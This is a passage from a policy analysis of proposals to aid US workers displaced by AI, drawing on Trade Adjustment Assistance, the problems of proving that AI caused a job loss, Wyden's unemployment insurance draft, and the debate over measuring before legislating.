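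The law gave the department 40 days to decide on a petition, but the department did not always meet that deadline. After Congress widened eligibility in 2009, petitions surged and many decisions took months. Workers who got a late decision could have used up much of their unemployment benefit before they knew whether they could afford a long course.

Researchers disagreed about whether the program worked. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica for the Labor Department compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Four years after losing their jobs, participants were still earning less, on average, than the comparison group. But people who chose trade aid may have had worse prospects to begin with, in ways the researchers could not see.

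The economist Benjamin Hyman got around that problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Some of the department's investigators approved petitions more readily than others, and workers had little control over which investigator they got, so Hyman could compare otherwise similar workers whose investigators were more or less lenient. Approval raised a worker's total earnings over ten years by about $50,000, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. Hyman used the Census Bureau's linked records of workers and employers, so better access to those records could also help show whether aid for workers affected by AI works.

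Trade aid ended for new applicants because a 2015 law set an expiry date. In the program's last year, its rules largely went back to those of 2002, the Congressional Research Service says. Those rules covered workers who made goods but not most workers who provided services. The same restriction in a similar program for AI would exclude most office workers. The Department of Labor (2022) had to stop deciding petitions from July 1, 2022. Workers who already received benefits could keep them, and Congress has continued to pay for those benefits, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports.

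People kept applying for Trade Adjustment Assistance after the program closed. By March 3, 2025, the Department of Labor held 1,147 undecided petitions covering 192,296 workers, and only 28 of the petitions predated the closure, according to its *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). The law barred staff from investigating any of them. S. 1449 (U.S. Senate, 2025) would revive trade aid and set rules for petitions that never got a decision.

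### What proof could a worker displaced by AI offer?

Trade leaves customs records and invoices from foreign suppliers, but AI often leaves no comparable records outside the employer's own files. The evidence would also vary widely from one worker to another.

| Worker | Possible evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Call center agent replaced by a chatbot | A WARN notice that mentions AI; records of calls the chatbot handled | The employer may deny AI's role, and small layoffs need no notice |
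| Translator at an agency that lost customers to AI | Customers' statements that they switched | Customers may not reply, or may have left for several reasons |
| Freelance illustrator | Old invoices and messages from clients | A client can stop ordering without giving a reason |
| Graduate who cannot find a first job | Figures showing less junior hiring in the occupation | They cannot show that this graduate would have got a job |

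The graduate's case is the hardest. Suppose 200 people apply to a bank that now hires 40 graduates a year instead of 50 because of AI. Of the 160 it rejects, 10, or about 6 percent, missed out because of AI, and nobody can say which 10. Yet the payroll data suggest that AI's effect is slower hiring of young people. Section 402 covers "job-seekers impacted by artificial intelligence" as well as dislocated workers, so the study would have to consider these job-seekers.

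Better data could help the department approve whole groups of workers, as it did for those who lost jobs to trade. If linked records showed that insurers using AI had cut their claims staff while similar insurers without it had not, the department could approve laid-off claims handlers without asking each one for proof. But the records would often arrive too late. A worker who lost a job in early January would use up 26 weeks of unemployment benefits by early July, probably before researchers had the first-quarter wage records.

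Section 402 would therefore have the study consider preliminary approval, followed by a fuller decision later. The study would also cover how much evidence to require, whether individuals or groups should petition, and whether the department could use AI to help decide. The evidence threshold greatly affects who gets help. In this made-up example, 1,000 people in occupations exposed to AI lose their jobs, 300 of them because of AI, and aid pays $500 a week for up to 26 weeks.

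| Rule | Who gets aid | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in an exposed occupation qualifies | All 1,000, for 26 weeks | $13 million |
| The employer must confirm that AI was the cause | 60 of the 300 displaced by AI, for 26 weeks | $0.8 million |
| Everyone gets eight weeks, then must offer proof | All 1,000 for eight weeks; 200 of the 300 for another 18 | $5.8 million |

The strict rule is cheap mainly because it misses 240 of the 300 people it is meant to help. The loose rule reaches all 300 but also pays 700 others. Whether paying those others is wasteful depends on why government should help. A claims handler who lost a job in a recession may struggle to pay rent just as much as one replaced by a chatbot. But the cause of the job loss matters more if the purpose is to compensate people for the effects of a particular technology, or to pay for longer retraining because their old occupation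 will not recover.

### Aid that does not depend on the cause

Unemployment insurance already pays people on the same terms whether they lose their jobs to AI, a recession or a failed business. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for strengthening this kind of support to reduce the harm of losing a job "for any reason".

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a draft bill with a similar aim on October 23, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits. The weekly payment would be at least 75 percent of a worker's average weekly earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum. Someone who earned $13,000 in that quarter, or $1,000 a week, would get $750. States could not set the maximum below two-thirds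 of their average weekly wage. They would have until January 2028 to comply.

Benefits could also last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026). CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) also describes this as doubling benefits to 52 weeks.

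The total could be higher. Wyden's draft builds on a 2025 bill, and a summary of that bill, Sen. Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), counts the 52 weeks as an addition to regular benefits. The 2025 bill used the three-month average unemployment rate.

| Unemployment rate in the 2025 bill | Extra weeks | Total with 26 regular weeks |
|---|---|---|
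| 5.5%, or a national rise of at least 0.5 points from its low in the past year | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

In the past 40 years, the national unemployment rate has reached 8.5 percent only after the 2008 financial crisis and early in the pandemic. The lower steps in the 2025 bill therefore matter more for AI, which could displace many workers without pushing the rate that high.

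A slow loss of jobs might not trigger even the lowest step. The shortfall in young workers' jobs at ADP's clients equals about 1 percent of all jobs at those companies, and it built up over three and a half years. If the whole country had lost jobs at that rate and all the missing workers were unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by about 0.3 percentage points a year. That is below the half-point trigger, although the rate could still eventually reach 5.5 percent.

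Aid of this kind requires a reliable unemployment rate but no evidence about AI. Funding to strengthen the Current Population Survey, which measures unemployment, could therefore do more to get help to people on time than a new survey question about chatbots.

Wyden's draft would also create two kinds of support outside regular unemployment insurance. One, a jobseeker's allowance, would cover people the present system leaves out, including gig workers. The 2025 version would have paid $250 a week, usually for up to 26 weeks, and included people looking for their first job. If the new version also includes them, a graduate could get help without showing that AI was the reason nobody was hiring.

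The other program, Transition Wages, does depend on why a worker lost their job. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) says it would support workers "displaced by AI disruption" while they retrain. Blake reports that they could get up to 26 additional weeks of support. Someone would have to decide whether AI had displaced each applicant, so the program would face the same problems of proof as the one in section 402.

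The draft's cosponsors are all Democrats, including their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer. It has little chance of advancing without support from Republicans, who control the Finance Committee.

### Measuring first or acting first

Banks called better data a first step toward helping workers learn the skills they need, and Representative Sara Jacobs has argued that Congress needs more information before it legislates. The case for waiting is that training money is easy to waste. If a workforce board paid $5,000 per person to train 100 people for an occupation that then collapsed, it would waste $500,000 and months of the students' time.

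Others think Congress already knows enough to begin helping workers. Equitable Growth, which published Beech's review of the gaps in federal data, also published *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026). The paper accepts that the pace and size of job losses are uncertain, but calls this "no excuse" for failing to help workers today.

Several supporters of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who also sponsors the AI DATA Act, make a similar case. His Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax large technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net. In Kelly's collection of endorsements, *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Gina Raimondo says lawmakers should "begin to act now". Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, recalls that internet policy came years after the consequences. Erika McEntarfer, the BLS commissioner whom Trump fired,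 knows the limits of the data better than most, and she also welcomed the bill's help for workers.

BLS's record supports the worry about delay, since JOLTS still had no occupational detail seven years after the Senate's 2019 request. If Congress passed only a data bill, it could claim to have responded to AI while displaced workers got no new help.

GovAI takes a position between the two. It wants better measurement, but also stronger unemployment insurance and labor policies that government can adjust and expand as AI's effects appear. It doubts that the training pilots, grants and employer tax credits in recent bills could expand fast enough if those effects came sooner or were worse than in past technological changes. It also wants plans in case AI drastically transforms the labor market.

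This is the most convincing of the three positions, because different policies need different facts. Officials need to know which occupations are likely to grow before they choose which ones to train people for, but they can extend benefits when unemployment rises using only the unemployment rate. The extra weeks cost nothing until the rate reaches the trigger. Wyden's draft would also raise regular benefits, however, which would cost money even if AI displaced nobody.

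The PREPARE Act would leave a long gap between measuring AI's effects on workers and helping them. If it became law in January 2027, the study of AI adjustment assistance could appear as late as January 2029. Congress would then have to pass another law to create and fund the program, and the Labor Department would have to set it up. Section 402 already calls for examining how pilot programs with random assignment could produce evidence. Congress could shorten the wait by funding a small pilot during the study, with participants chosen by lottery if too many people applied.
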